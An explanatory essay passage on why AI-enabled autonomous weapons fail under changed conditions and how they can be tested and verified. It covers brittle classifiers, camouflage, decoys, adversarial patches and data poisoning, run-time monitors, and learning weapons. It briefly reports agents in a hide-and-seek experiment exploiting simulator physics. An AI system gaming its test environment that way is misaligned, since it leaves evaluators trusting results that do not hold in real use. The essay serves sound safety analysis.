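Two agents with the same average success rate can differ in how predictably they fail. Suppose one agent succeeds 90% of the time on every task, while another always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth. Both average 90%. Rabanser and colleagues score consistency on each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the success rate, so the agent that might fail anywhere scores 0.64 and the other scores 1. A commander could learn which task the consistent agent fails and assign that task to someone else.

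Across 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose much faster than reliability. Rabanser and colleagues say consistency and predictability most need work. Both matter a great deal for a weapon, which has to hold fire when it is likely to be wrong.

This supports Amodei's second premise, though not conclusively, because the tasks were not military and developers have since released more capable models. But Rabanser and colleagues left out deliberate attacks on the agents, whereas an enemy would constantly try to deceive a weapon. It would be irresponsible to infer from these results that a language model was ready to choose targets unsupervised where civilians live.

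The claim concerns frontier AI, so it does not apply to the Phalanx or the Harpy, which contain none, or to the small neural networks on Ukrainian drones. It also does not imply that a language model would be too unreliable for every mission. Even mediocre recognition can produce few wrongful attacks where nearly everything in the area is a warship, for the same reason that the software in the table did well when half the objects were targets.

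### Reliable enough by what standard

Amodei's mention of professional troops suggests one standard, that a weapon should do at least as well as a soldier. This is attractive because an army that rejects a weapon that makes fewer mistakes than its soldiers accepts unnecessary wrongful deaths. Researchers who applied the standard would have to choose which soldiers to test, since a rested specialist and a frightened conscript would perform very differently.

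A weapon can have a lower error rate than soldiers and still increase the harm. Suppose that soldiers wrongly flag 0.2% of civilian vehicles and a machine flags 0.1%. Among 9,900 civilian vehicles, the soldiers would flag about 20 and the machine about 10. But if the army searches five times as many vehicles because the machine is cheap, the machine will flag about 50. The average error rate can also hide a particular weakness. For example, a machine could make fewer mistakes than soldiers overall but more with ambulances.

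Scharre instead compares autonomous weapons with similar weapons that keep a person in the loop. This standard is easier to apply because armies already know a good deal about the weapons they own. It also allows for error, since every weapon sometimes hits the wrong thing. Choosing which weapon to compare against is difficult. Almost anything that can recognise a vehicle is more discriminating than a landmine, but a guided missile whose crew has studied the target for a day is much harder to match.

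Existing weapons also improve. Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026) reports that Russia's guided bombs became significantly more accurate this year, which researchers attribute to better satellite guidance. A drone that compared well with those bombs in 2025 might not now. The comparison again leaves out whether the target was a proper one, since a bomb's accuracy is only its ability to land where someone aimed it.

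An absolute limit caps the error rate regardless of how well soldiers or older weapons perform. Rabanser and colleagues cite an example from civil aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of no more than one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours. The loitering munition that makes one wrongful attack in 1,000 hours would miss that target by a factor of a million. A wrongful strike usually kills fewer people than an airliner crash, which might justify a looser limit, but even one a thousand times looser would exclude the weapon. It would also be very hard to prove that any weapon met such a limit.

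The aviation limit is too strict for war if it would rule out a weapon that is safer than every available alternative. A looser limit on total harm would still be useful, because a better weapon can do more damage overall if it is used more. An army could require a weapon to outperform its soldiers on the same mission. It could also decide how many wrongful attacks it would accept from all weapons of that type before grounding them, much as regulators ground a model of airliner after crashes. It would then need to find out about the wrongful attacks, which is difficult when a drone has no video link and destroys itself on impact.

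## Why trained systems fail in unfamiliar conditions

A weapon's error rate applies only in conditions like those in which it was measured. Trained systems tend to be brittle, meaning that their performance drops sharply when conditions differ from those in training. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that even a difference a person would expect not to matter can cause this drop.

A brittle system can be more reliable on average than one that isn't brittle. Suppose one system correctly identifies 80% of vehicles in any weather, while another identifies 98% in clear weather and 40% in snow. If it snows on one mission in ten, the second system still averages about 92%, and it remains the better choice until snow falls on nearly a third of missions. But a commander can make that calculation only if someone has tested the system in snow. Without that test, the commander knows only the 98%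 figure, and the army learns about the lower accuracy when it uses the system in snow.

### How a classifier learns the wrong cues

Training adjusts a classifier until it labels the training images correctly, whichever features it uses to do so. Russian military vehicles often share camouflage schemes and markings, which recognition software learns as part of the pattern, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* (2026).

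A toy classifier with two cues shows how a trained system can fail in unfamiliar conditions. In its training images, every military truck has a military shape and green paint, and no civilian truck has either. Either cue separates the two groups perfectly, so nothing in the training favours shape over paint. Suppose the classifier learns to give one point for the shape and four for the paint, then subtracts 2.5 from the total to get a score *s*. It converts this score into a confidence of 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)) that the truck is military.

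| Truck | Score | Confidence that it is military |
|---|---|---|
| Military shape, green paint | 2.5 | 92% |
| Civilian shape, other paint | −2.5 | 8% |
| Civilian shape, green paint | 1.5 | 82% |
| Military shape, striped paint | −1.5 | 18% |

The classifier would get a perfect score on more images from the same collection, because they would contain only trucks like the first two. But it gets the green civilian truck and the striped military truck wrong, with 82% confidence each time. Its confidence depends on how strongly the learned cues are present, not on whether the truck resembles anything in the training images. A real network has far more weights, so engineers can't simply read off which cues it uses.

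Scharre describes an extreme case from a 2015 study. Neural networks that were generally as good as people at identifying objects mistook images resembling static or wavy lines for animals and other things, with more than 99.6% confidence. Overconfidence is still a problem. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) analyses neural networks that detect objects by radar. When conditions have shifted, performance estimates based on the networks' own confidence tend to be too high.

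### Two military tests

The US Air Force saw the same overconfidence in a test of an experimental target-recognition program, which Major General Daniel Simpson described in 2021. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a Defense One report, the program did well in perfect conditions, when a sensor viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When the program received data from a different sensor that viewed several missiles from almost directly above, its accuracy was about 25%.

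The 90% in the headline was the program's confidence in its answers, not a result that officials had measured or predicted. Simpson found this confidence more worrying than the low accuracy, and blamed the training data. If the program was about 90% confident in each answer, a confidence threshold of 85% would have accepted every answer, and three in four would have been wrong. The only evidence is a general's summary of one test, which doesn't give the number of images. The angle, the sensor and the number of missiles all changed together, so it is impossible to tell which change caused the failure.

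US Marines exposed a different weakness in a detector built by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Scharre tells the story in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* summarises it. The Marines spent six days walking around in front of the detector so that engineers could train it to recognise people. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to touch the robot without being detected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held branches from a fir tree in front of him.

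The algorithm had learned to detect people walking, "not humans somersaulting", as Scharre put it in a passage quoted by Business Insider. The story is a DARPA official's recollection of one informal game, and Scharre told Task & Purpose that it did not show what AI could do in 2023. It is still a clear example of a detector missing people whom any sentry would have noticed. Such misses could also endanger civilians, because software meant to hold fire when bystanders are near has to detect someone who is crawling or carrying a large box.

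Maven, the American targeting software, showed a similar drop in performance. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, but Maven's figure fell to 30% in snow, according to 2024 Bloomberg reporting summarised by the Kyiv Independent. The summary gives no figure for soldiers in snow, so it cannot show how much of the drop came from brittleness and how much from snow making tanks harder for anyone to see.

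### What changes between training and use

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes several kinds. In the table, *x* is the image and *y* is its correct label.

| Kind of shift | What changes | Military example |
|---|---|---|
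| Covariate shift | What the images look like, *p*(*x*) | Snow covers the vehicles and the fields |
| Label shift | The mix of objects, *p*(*y*), though each kind looks the same as before | The enemy withdraws its tanks, leaving mostly civilian vehicles |
| Concept shift | The correct label for the same image, *p*(*y* given *x*) | One side captures the other's tank and starts using it |

Better image recognition helps a weapon identify objects in snow, but it cannot determine who is driving a captured tank. Label shift, a change in how common each type of object is, can make a weapon more dangerous even if its recognition has not deteriorated, because false alarms make up a larger share of detections when real targets are rare. The software may also have no category for new equipment.

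Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US policy group, wrote in April 2026 that Maven's image recognition was initially trained on imagery from American operations in the Middle East and Afghanistan. When the Americans tried to use it to monitor refugee movements in Ukraine early in the war, it was of little use on the new terrain until they added satellite images of Ukraine to the training data.

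Developers can also make a system brittle while trying to improve it. In an example from Simmons-Edler and colleagues, developers train a weapon on data from many climates but test it only in temperate Europe. They keep adjusting it until it performs well there, which can make it perform worse in the tropics.

### Too few pictures of the right things

Some categories are missing from training data because examples are too rare, too expensive or too dangerous to collect, according to the 2025 review of distribution shift. A carmaker that needs more pictures of pedestrians can send out more cars with cameras, but an army has much less opportunity to photograph an enemy's newest missile launcher, especially from the angles at which a weapon's sensors might view it.

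*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested how well detectors trained on public data work on military footage. The researchers, from European defence companies and institutes, ran eight families of publicly available detectors on 3,316 frames of new footage from France and Norway. The footage was private, so none of the detectors could have been trained on it. It included tanks and armoured vehicles, some partly hidden by trees or filmed in snow. The detectors only had to find people and vehicles, not tell a tank from a car.

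The best detector scored 29% on average precision, a measure that rises when a detector finds more of the objects and raises fewer false alarms. On a stricter version of the measure, no detector reached 10% for small objects seen from the air, which is how a drone sees most of its targets.

These scores are not the share of targets found, and some were low for an unimportant reason. For example, a detector could lose credit for leaving the gun barrel out of the box it drew around a tank. Small and half-hidden objects are also hard to detect even in familiar footage. The study therefore doesn't measure how well a weapon trained on military images would do, but it does show that good public software is a poor substitute for such images. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on data from the intended setting is still crucial.

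### Camouflage and decoys

Snow can make a classifier fail by accident, but an enemy will deliberately look for conditions in which it fails. In 2026 Russian forces began painting military trucks in zebra stripes as Ukraine stepped up AI-assisted drone attacks on Russian supply vehicles. Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, said the paint makes the trucks "out of distribution", meaning they no longer resemble the classifier's training images. He said in his laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) that the stripes should work only briefly, until developers retrain the classifier on thousands of images of striped vehicles.

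It is not clear how well the stripes work even before that. TWZ's *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* reports that a person still supervises the critical decisions of many AI-assisted drones. Against those drones, the paint would help mainly while software is searching alone, and a person may spot a striped truck more easily than a green one. Retraining also has a risk, because the classifier may learn to treat stripes as a sign of a target if every striped vehicle in the new images is military.

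Camouflage makes a classifier miss real targets, and decoys make it flag false ones. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes the foam and plywood decoys that Russia launches alongside armed drones. The decoys carry a lens that reflects radar strongly enough to make them look like armed Shahed drones to air defences. According to media reports, they make up about half of the drones in Russian attacks. Each decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million. Russian troops have also reportedly put mannequins in trenches, according to *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones* (Miller, 2026).

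Maurin, who worked in a command post at Pokrovsk and now runs a company that makes decoys, thinks a new kind of fake may fool a classifier at first. He also thinks developers can train the classifier to recognise fakes they know about. He rightly calls the effect on classifiers a hypothesis, since the evidence that decoys waste expensive missiles does not show how often they fool trained software.

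### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is designed to make a model fail, often with a change that a person would ignore. ARI cites research in which pieces of tape on a stop sign led image-recognition software to classify it as a speed-limit sign. An enemy can also slip misleading examples into the training data, which is called data poisoning. This is hard to notice because the software then works exactly as it was trained to.

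The kind of mistake matters as much as how often it happens, because a weapon that fails to detect a tank does nothing, while one that mistakes a bus for a tank may attack the bus. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) tested patterns designed to disrupt object recognition, including on driving scenes unlike those used to design the patterns. Some small vision-language models failed less often on the unfamiliar scenes, but their failures shifted from mostly missing objects to mostly reporting them in the wrong place or as something else. Other software that relies on the models' output cannot detect these mistakes. Conventional detectors changed much less.

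### What happened to self-driving cars

Armies rarely publish their weapons' failures, so Cummings looked at self-driving cars, whose operators must report crashes to American regulators. She sorted the 2023 crashes in California into four categories.

| Cause of crash | Share | Anticipated by designers, according to Cummings |
|---|---|---|
| Possible false detections | 50% | No |
| Unexpected actions by others | 33% | No |
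| Missed detections | 10% | Yes |
| Planning errors | 7% | Yes |

By Cummings's count, 83% of the crashes were of kinds that the designers had not anticipated and discovered only on real roads. That figure is less damning than it sounds, because designers work on the failures they expect, so the crashes that remain should mostly be of other kinds. Cummings writes that researchers have long known that these cars can detect obstacles that aren't there. The designers may have been surprised by how often the cars would brake for such obstacles and be hit from behind.

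A sensible precaution can go wrong, as it did in a 2023 crash in San Francisco. A human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a self-driving car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked but struck her, and she fell underneath. It had no sensors to detect her there, so it pulled over to the kerb, which is usually safe after a collision, and dragged her about six metres. An automatic response that makes a weapon safe in most emergencies could do similar harm in one its designers had not imagined.

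Driving resembles war in that software has to interpret camera images and react to people who do unexpected things. Driving is easier because other drivers are not trying to make the car fail and carmakers have far more data to train on. But a weapon often has a safer option when its software is uncertain. A drone can usually fly on without attacking, while a car that stops suddenly in traffic can cause a crash. Some weapons also work in much simpler surroundings than a city street, such as open water. The crash figures are therefore better evidence that designers will be surprised than of how often weapons will fail.

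### Identical copies and chain reactions

The same brittle classifier may run on thousands of drones at once, and Scharre worries that identical weapons could fail together. Suppose 500 drones each encounter a civilian truck of a type missing from their training images. If each drone had a separate 1% chance of attacking, about five would attack, and more than 15 almost never would. If instead there were a 1% chance that the shared software mistakes this type of truck for a target, the average would still be five attacks, but 99% of the time no drones would attack, and 1% of the time all 500 would.

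A field trial with a few drones would probably find no problem in the second case. Having one drone check another's target would not help either, because two copies of the same software looking at the same truck are likely to make the same mistake. Both would be wrong only once in 10,000 times if their mistakes were independent.

Failures can also grow when automated systems react to each other. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares lost nearly 10% of its value within minutes. American regulators concluded that a trading program had carried out a very large sale in 20 minutes, when such a sale would normally take several hours. High-speed trading programs reacted to the sale and to one another, and prices collapsed.

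Other researchers dispute that account. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a trader in London with manipulating the market, and one regulator said he was at least partly responsible for the conditions that led to the crash. Scharre concludes that several causes probably combined, and that automated trading at least made the crash worse.

Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* warns that autonomous weapons could similarly escalate a crisis into a "flash war". Suppose two armies' weapons face each other across a border, and one fires by mistake. If each side answers every shot with an average of 1.5 shots, the tenth reply will be about 58 shots. If each side answers with 0.8, the exchange soon stops. Even thorough tests of its own weapons might not show either side which will happen, because the result also depends on the other side's software.

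Nobody has reported a flash war, and the 2010 stock market crash is only an analogy. An important difference, Scharre notes, is that stock markets have regulators who can impose "circuit breakers" to halt trading when prices fall too fast. No one can do this for two armies at war. Each army could limit how many shots its weapons fire before a person must approve more, but an army that fears a real attack may not want its weapons to stop.

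### How far the remedies go

Training larger models on more varied data may only partly solve this problem. In the European study, bigger models generally did better than smaller ones. But *SULAND v2* (2026), a test of software that finds landmines in images from drones and ground robots, found that larger models did not consistently handle unfamiliar terrain better. The detectors also ranked differently on familiar and unfamiliar terrain, so an army that bought the one with the best ordinary test score might not get the most robust one. More varied data should help with conditions that developers can anticipate and either photograph or create artificially, but much less with anything new an enemy invents.

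Adding a second sensor can help if the two fail for different reasons. Suppose a camera and a radar each mistake 2% of civilian vehicles for targets, and the weapon attacks only when both agree. If their mistakes are independent, the false-alarm rate falls to 0.04%. If each detects 95% of real targets, the pair would still find about 90%. A decoy would have to fool both sensors. But radar has its own weaknesses, and *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists changes in the target's position, background noise and jamming among the conditions that radar recognition has to withstand. If an enemy jams the radar, the army must choose between a weapon that stops attacking and one that relies on the camera alone.

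Fast updates from the front are a good answer to zebra stripes, and Ukrainian developers keep their models small partly so that they can retrain them quickly. But someone has to obtain and label the new images first, and the old model keeps making mistakes in the meantime. An update can also make a model worse at something else, and all drones that receive the same update will share its faults. When Liezenga and colleagues trained one detector further on civilian drone footage, its score on images taken from the air rose from 17.5% to 27.1%, but its score on images taken from the ground fell from 26.9% to 18.9%.

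Software can also monitor a model for signs that conditions have changed, so that the weapon holds fire when they have. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) compares the speed and accuracy of three tools for this. Speed matters because a warning is useless if it comes after the drone has attacked. The radar study proposes comparing the mix of objects that a detector reports with the mix in its training data. If tanks made up a tenth of the training examples and suddenly make up half of the reports, something may be wrong with the detector, or there may simply be more tanks in the area.

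Defenders of trained systems can fairly reply that older weapons are brittle too. Scharre recalls that eight F-22 fighters lost their onboard computer systems when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles because its satellites mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for launches. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and reported a malfunction. He could do this because he knew things about war that the system could not take into account.

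Soldiers do not always respond as well as Petrov did. A tired soldier in a snowstorm will also do worse than a rested one in a clear-weather test, so researchers should compare people and software in the same bad conditions. If the software still makes fewer mistakes, its brittleness is a poor reason to prefer the soldier for that task, though soldiers are less likely than copies of the same software to all make the same mistake at once.

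For now, the most dependable remedy is to limit trained weapons to narrow missions in conditions that people have tested and can check beforehand. Ihor Matviyuk, the director of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told Military Times in 2026 that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets at the front because they are camouflaged. He thinks it works in large offensives, when vehicles are in the open. An army could use it only in those offensives, although the enemy could respond by painting its vehicles to make them harder to detect.

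## Whether autonomous weapons can be tested and verified

A military that limits a weapon to the conditions it was tested in has to know how much those tests can show. Engineers can test a naval gun by launching target missiles at it over open water and counting how many it fails to hit. Testing a drone that searches a town for armoured vehicles is much harder, because nobody can list everything it may encounter there.

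### Verification, validation, predictability and understandability

Verification means showing that a system meets its specification, and validation means showing that the specification fits the real task. The Patriot that shot down the Tornado in 2003 may have applied its classification criteria exactly as written, in which case verification would have revealed no fault. The failure was in validation, because the criteria were much too broad for the threat from Iraq.

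In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, Holland Michel (2020) explains that AI should be predictable, meaning that it does what people expect, and understandable, meaning that it does so for intelligible reasons. A weapon can have either quality without the other. A landmine's mechanism is easy to understand, but nobody can predict who will step on it. Conversely, a tester who has shown a neural network 50,000 images of trucks can predict how often it will misclassify similar images without knowing why.

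Understanding how a classifier works becomes more useful when conditions change. Engineers who know that it relies on green paint to recognize trucks can predict that striped trucks will fool it before an enemy uses any.

How understandable a system is also depends on who is trying to understand it and how much time they have. Wood and Rebera distinguish systems that nobody could understand in principle from those that particular people cannot understand in practice, because they lack the training or there are too many weights to examine. If developers retrain a model every few weeks, a new version may replace it before anyone has finished reviewing it.

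### How many clean tests are enough

If a weapon has a probability *p* of making a wrongful attack in each trial, the probability that it makes none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers often find the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%, and call it the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at 50 trials a day |
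|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 6 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 2 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 20 months |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million | 164 years |

A system that completes 30 trials without failing could still have a failure rate of nearly 10%. Civil aviation's target is no more than one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours, and demonstrating that through testing alone would take three billion hours without one. Aircraft makers therefore have to rely heavily on analysing the design and on backup systems that fail independently.

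A weapon that is more reliable than required can also fail the test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 30,000, three times better than a requirement of 1 in 10,000, it has only a 37% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. Testers can continue after one failure, but they then need about 47,000 trials in total to support the same claim.

These figures assume that the trials are independent. Suppose testers fly a drone past each of 100 scenes 300 times, for a total of 30,000 trials. Software that handles a scene correctly once will probably do so the next 299 times, so the tests provide evidence closer to that of 100 independent trials. The bound is therefore closer to 3% than to 0.01%.

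The trials must also resemble the weapon's actual use. If a tenth of the 30,000 trials take place in snow, those 3,000 trials without a failure rule out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 in snow. New enemy tactics are a harder problem, because testers cannot run trials against tactics that nobody has invented yet.

Finally, the software must stay the same throughout the trials. A developer who updates it every two weeks and runs 50 trials a day completes 700 trials on each version. If none of them fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 230. Engineers can argue that a small change leaves most of the earlier evidence valid, but their estimate then depends on that argument as well as on the number of trials.

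Testing only the part that recognises targets is much cheaper. A camera beside a busy road could record 30,000 civilian vehicles within days, and engineers could run every new version of the classifier on the recording overnight. The results would be good evidence about false alarms on that road in that weather, but not about what happens when the drone's camera shakes, its navigation drifts or its link fails.

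### Simulators and test ranges

A computer can simulate a million flights and include events too dangerous to stage, such as a child running in front of a target. But this only shows how the software behaves in the simulated world. The players in OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment rode boxes around because the simulator allowed it. A weapon that passes every simulated test may likewise depend on something true only in the simulator.

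*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a civilian project in which a robot arm had to find a good place to grip a piece of space debris, catch it and pull it closer without a collision. The engineers wrote 20 requirements and tested the system in a simulator and on a physical rig. Some requirements that the system seemed to meet in simulation exceeded what the hardware could do.

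Cummings draws a similar lesson from self-driving cars. She warns that relying only on simulation to test weapons could lead to catastrophic oversights, and wants governments to build physical ranges for testing AI. A range has real dust, glare and vibration, and its staff can hire people to try to fool the weapon, as the Marines fooled DARPA's detector with a cardboard box. But each trial costs far more than a simulated one, so a range cannot run tens of thousands for every update. It is better suited to finding unexpected problems, which engineers can then add to the simulator.

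### Proofs about code

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, rather than counts of test results, to show that code has a given property for every possible input. Engineers state the property precisely and usually use software to check each step of the proof.

Suppose a drone must never send a firing command outside its permitted zone or after its time limit. The engineers first show that no firing command has gone out when the program starts. They then show that if the rule has held so far, no next step can break it. Together, these two steps prove that the rule holds however long the program runs, which no number of trials could establish.

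Formal verification works on real aircraft software. In a DARPA programme in the 2010s, engineers rebuilt part of an unmanned helicopter's software around an operating-system core with a formal proof of correctness. Hackers who started with control of one compartment of the software could not break out of it to reach the flight controls.

The proof covers only the code. If an enemy feeds the drone false satellite-navigation signals, the drone may fire from outside the zone even though its software correctly follows the rule for the position it has calculated. To prove a property, engineers must also be able to define it precisely. "Inside these coordinates" is easy to define, but no one has a formula for "this truck belongs to the enemy".

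### Proofs about neural networks

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) contrasts neural networks with deterministic software, and says that nobody can test a network exhaustively or easily reason about its correctness. This contrast is too sharp, because most networks are deterministic once trained, and nobody can exhaustively test a large conventional program either. The difference is that programmers organise conventional code into purposeful steps that a proof can follow, while engineers cannot easily read any such organisation in a network's weights.

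Proofs about networks are still possible. Consider the toy classifier that gave a truck one point for a military shape and four for green paint, then subtracted 2.5. A green military truck scores 2.5, and any positive score means "military". Suppose that dirt and poor light can weaken each cue by up to a fifth, from 1 to 0.8. The lowest possible score is then

0.8 × 1 + 0.8 × 4 − 2.5 = 1.5,

which is still positive. This proves that no combination of dirt and poor light within those limits can change the answer. If each cue could fall by half, the lowest score would be zero and the proof would fail. Zebra stripes remove the green-paint cue completely, so the proof does not cover them.

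A real network is harder to verify because its units typically pass on positive sums and replace negative ones with zero. Each unit can therefore be on or off, and the arithmetic is different for every combination. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of prototype collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft. Each network had only five inputs and 300 such units, but those units have about 10^90 combinations, so the proof software had to rule out almost all of them without checking each one.

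Verification tools have since handled some image classifiers with millions of weights. They usually prove that very small changes to the pixels of one image cannot alter the answer. This is useful against some adversarial inputs, but the proof does not cover a tank photographed from a new angle, because nearly every pixel differs. Farrell and colleagues report that researchers have also verified networks that interpret sonar images for an underwater vehicle following a pipe or cable. They combined this with analysis of the vehicle's overall behaviour, because a proof about the network alone would not establish that the vehicle stays on course.

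### Monitors with a simple backup

Engineers can also leave the complicated software unproved and add a run-time monitor, which checks a few conditions while the weapon operates. If one of these conditions is about to fail, the monitor switches control to a simple controller that engineers have verified.

Suppose a trained network flies a drone at 40 metres per second and the monitor checks its position every half second. The drone needs 100 metres to turn around, and its position may be wrong by 30 metres. The monitor has to act at least

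40 × 0.5 + 100 + 30 = 150 metres

before the edge of the zone. If it does, and if those three figures are right, the drone will stay inside whatever the network does. Engineers have to prove only that the monitor and the turning manoeuvre work.

In the space-debris project, monitors detected faults that the engineers had deliberately introduced. Farrell and colleagues also describe a project in which mine-inspection drones retrace their path and land if they lose their signal underground, where satellite navigation does not work.

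Monitors work well for location, time, height and the number of shots. They cannot detect whether the network has misclassified a tractor as a tank unless they have a recogniser that is better than the network's or at least fails in different ways. Arkin's ethical governor has the same weakness.

The simple controller also needs a safe action to fall back on. For a drone over a town, this is usually to hold fire and fly home. If a ship's gun holds fire as a missile approaches, the crew may die, so its designers have no equally safe fallback.

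### Weapons that learn during use

The case that Lundgren and Wood make against fielding weapons that learn during use has four steps:

1. An army should field a weapon only if it has good evidence of how the weapon will behave.
2. Evidence from tests applies only to the version that people tested.
3. A weapon that learns during use turns itself into a different version.
4. Therefore an army lacks good evidence about such a weapon once it has learned something.

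*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) quotes a 2016 Pentagon advisory study that called conventional testing "inadequate for testing software that learns and adapts". That criticism applied to the methods available at the time and does not mean that no method could work.

The argument does not apply to most weapons that use trained networks, because their developers freeze the weights before launch. A Ukrainian drone may run a network that engineers retrained last week on footage from the front, but the network does not change during flight. The engineers can test each frozen version, though they may have little time to do it.

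The premise that evidence applies only to the tested version is also too strong, because some test results still hold after a weapon learns if its learning is restricted. Suppose a drone attacks objects that its classifier scores above 90%, and learning can only raise that threshold. The tested version would have attacked anything the drone attacks after learning, so the drone's false-alarm rate on any given set of objects cannot rise. It may miss more targets, and it may fly longer before using its warhead and so meet more civilian vehicles, but the testers can calculate these effects in advance.

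Engineers could extend this idea to other bounded updates. A drone might adjust its steering to compensate for a damaged propeller, within a range where engineers have proved it stays controllable. The proof covers every adjustment the drone can make. Nobody has a comparable guarantee for a drone that learns a new type of target, because the purpose of that learning is to make it attack things the tested version would not have attacked.

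A weapon could also retest itself. It might carry 30,000 images of civilian vehicles and reject any update that wrongly flags one as a target. This would catch many bad updates, but an update with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 would still pass 5% of the time. If the weapon tested 100 such updates, about five would pass by chance. The stored images would also predate the change in conditions that presumably led the weapon to learn.

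The argument therefore succeeds against unrestricted learning, especially learning new targets, but not against learning within limits that engineers can analyse. Unrestricted learning could also make an attack harder to investigate. Wood and Rebera point out that if a system can rewrite its program during operation, people may be unable to establish what code was running. A log of every change would help, but a munition that explodes on impact may destroy its log.

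### Agents that keep a memory

An AI agent with frozen weights can still change its behaviour by adding to its notes. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a system of agents that will continuously scan intelligence and present commanders with options, and promised "rigorous testing". Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, examined whether such systems could be rigorously tested.

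A review of 240 documented testing practices identified eight assumptions behind them, such as that testers can specify the inputs, that behaviour is repeatable and that evidence stays current. AI agents weaken all eight. They choose their own sources, call on other agents and carry memories from one task to the next, so an agent may no longer behave as it did when it passed its test, even if nobody has updated it.

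Errors also accumulate over a long task. If an agent completes each step correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes 20 steps without a mistake only 82% of the time. In practice, one step's output is the next step's input, so an early mistake can make later ones more likely, though the agent may also detect and correct the mistake.

Richard and colleagues divide the case for fielding a system into claims about how it must behave, evidence, and an argument that the evidence supports the claims. They think the argument is the weak part for agents, because an army can run every required test and still have no good reason to expect the same behaviour in service. They conclude that the documented methods cannot support a broad claim such as "this system is safe", but that narrower claims may be possible as methods mature. For example, an army could claim that an agent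 stays within a defined mission and that its results vary by no more than a stated amount.

They also want the evidence to have an expiry date and a named owner, which is a sensible response to a system that changes with use. Another would be to erase an agent's memory after each mission, though this would also erase anything useful the agent had learned.

### American testing rules

The United States has unusually detailed public rules. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. Testers must look for unanticipated behaviour and check that developers can quickly reprogram an AI-enabled weapon on new data. Changes made after the first operational tests must also be tested to make sure they have not weakened critical safety features.

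These requirements are in tension, because the faster developers reprogram a weapon, the less time testers have with each version. The rules on later changes would also make it very difficult to field a weapon that learned freely in flight, since it would change when nobody could test it. The directive does not explicitly ban such weapons.

Many autonomous weapons also need two reviews by senior officials, one before formal development and one before fielding. In the second review, two undersecretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must confirm that the weapon has been tested under realistic conditions and that someone will monitor it for changes in its data, surroundings and use. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, targets or intended environment, such as moving a drone from the desert to the Arctic, can require new reviews.

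Some weapons, including supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles or drones, are exempt from these senior reviews but must still be tested. The deputy secretary can also waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need. The waiver clause does not mention the separate testing requirements, but a waiver removes the step in which senior officials check that the testing was done.

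The directive sets no maximum failure rate. It asks developers to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", which leaves someone else to decide what is acceptable. In comments for CNAS (2023), Scharre noted another weakness. The earlier edition required testing and training to "ensure" that weapons would work as expected, while the 2023 edition requires them to "provide sufficient confidence". The new wording is weaker but more accurate, because even 30,000 trials without a failure cannot guarantee this.

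Lawyers depend on the same evidence. The directive requires a preliminary legal review before development and a full one before fielding. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I imposes a similar duty on states that have joined the protocol, which the United States has not. A lawyer deciding whether a weapon can distinguish soldiers from civilians needs to know how often it fails to, and under what conditions. If the weapon was tested only in clear weather, the lawyer has no sound basis for judging its use in snow.

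### Who does the testing

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is responsible for much of this work, and the director's office is independent of the armed services that buy the weapons. The office oversees standards for realistic tests, approves test plans for major programmes and decides when a changed weapon needs more testing.

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 46: 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He said in the order that a review had found redundant and non-essential functions. Testing can continue with a smaller office because the armed services and manufacturers run most tests themselves, but fewer people without a stake in the result can question how the tests were done.

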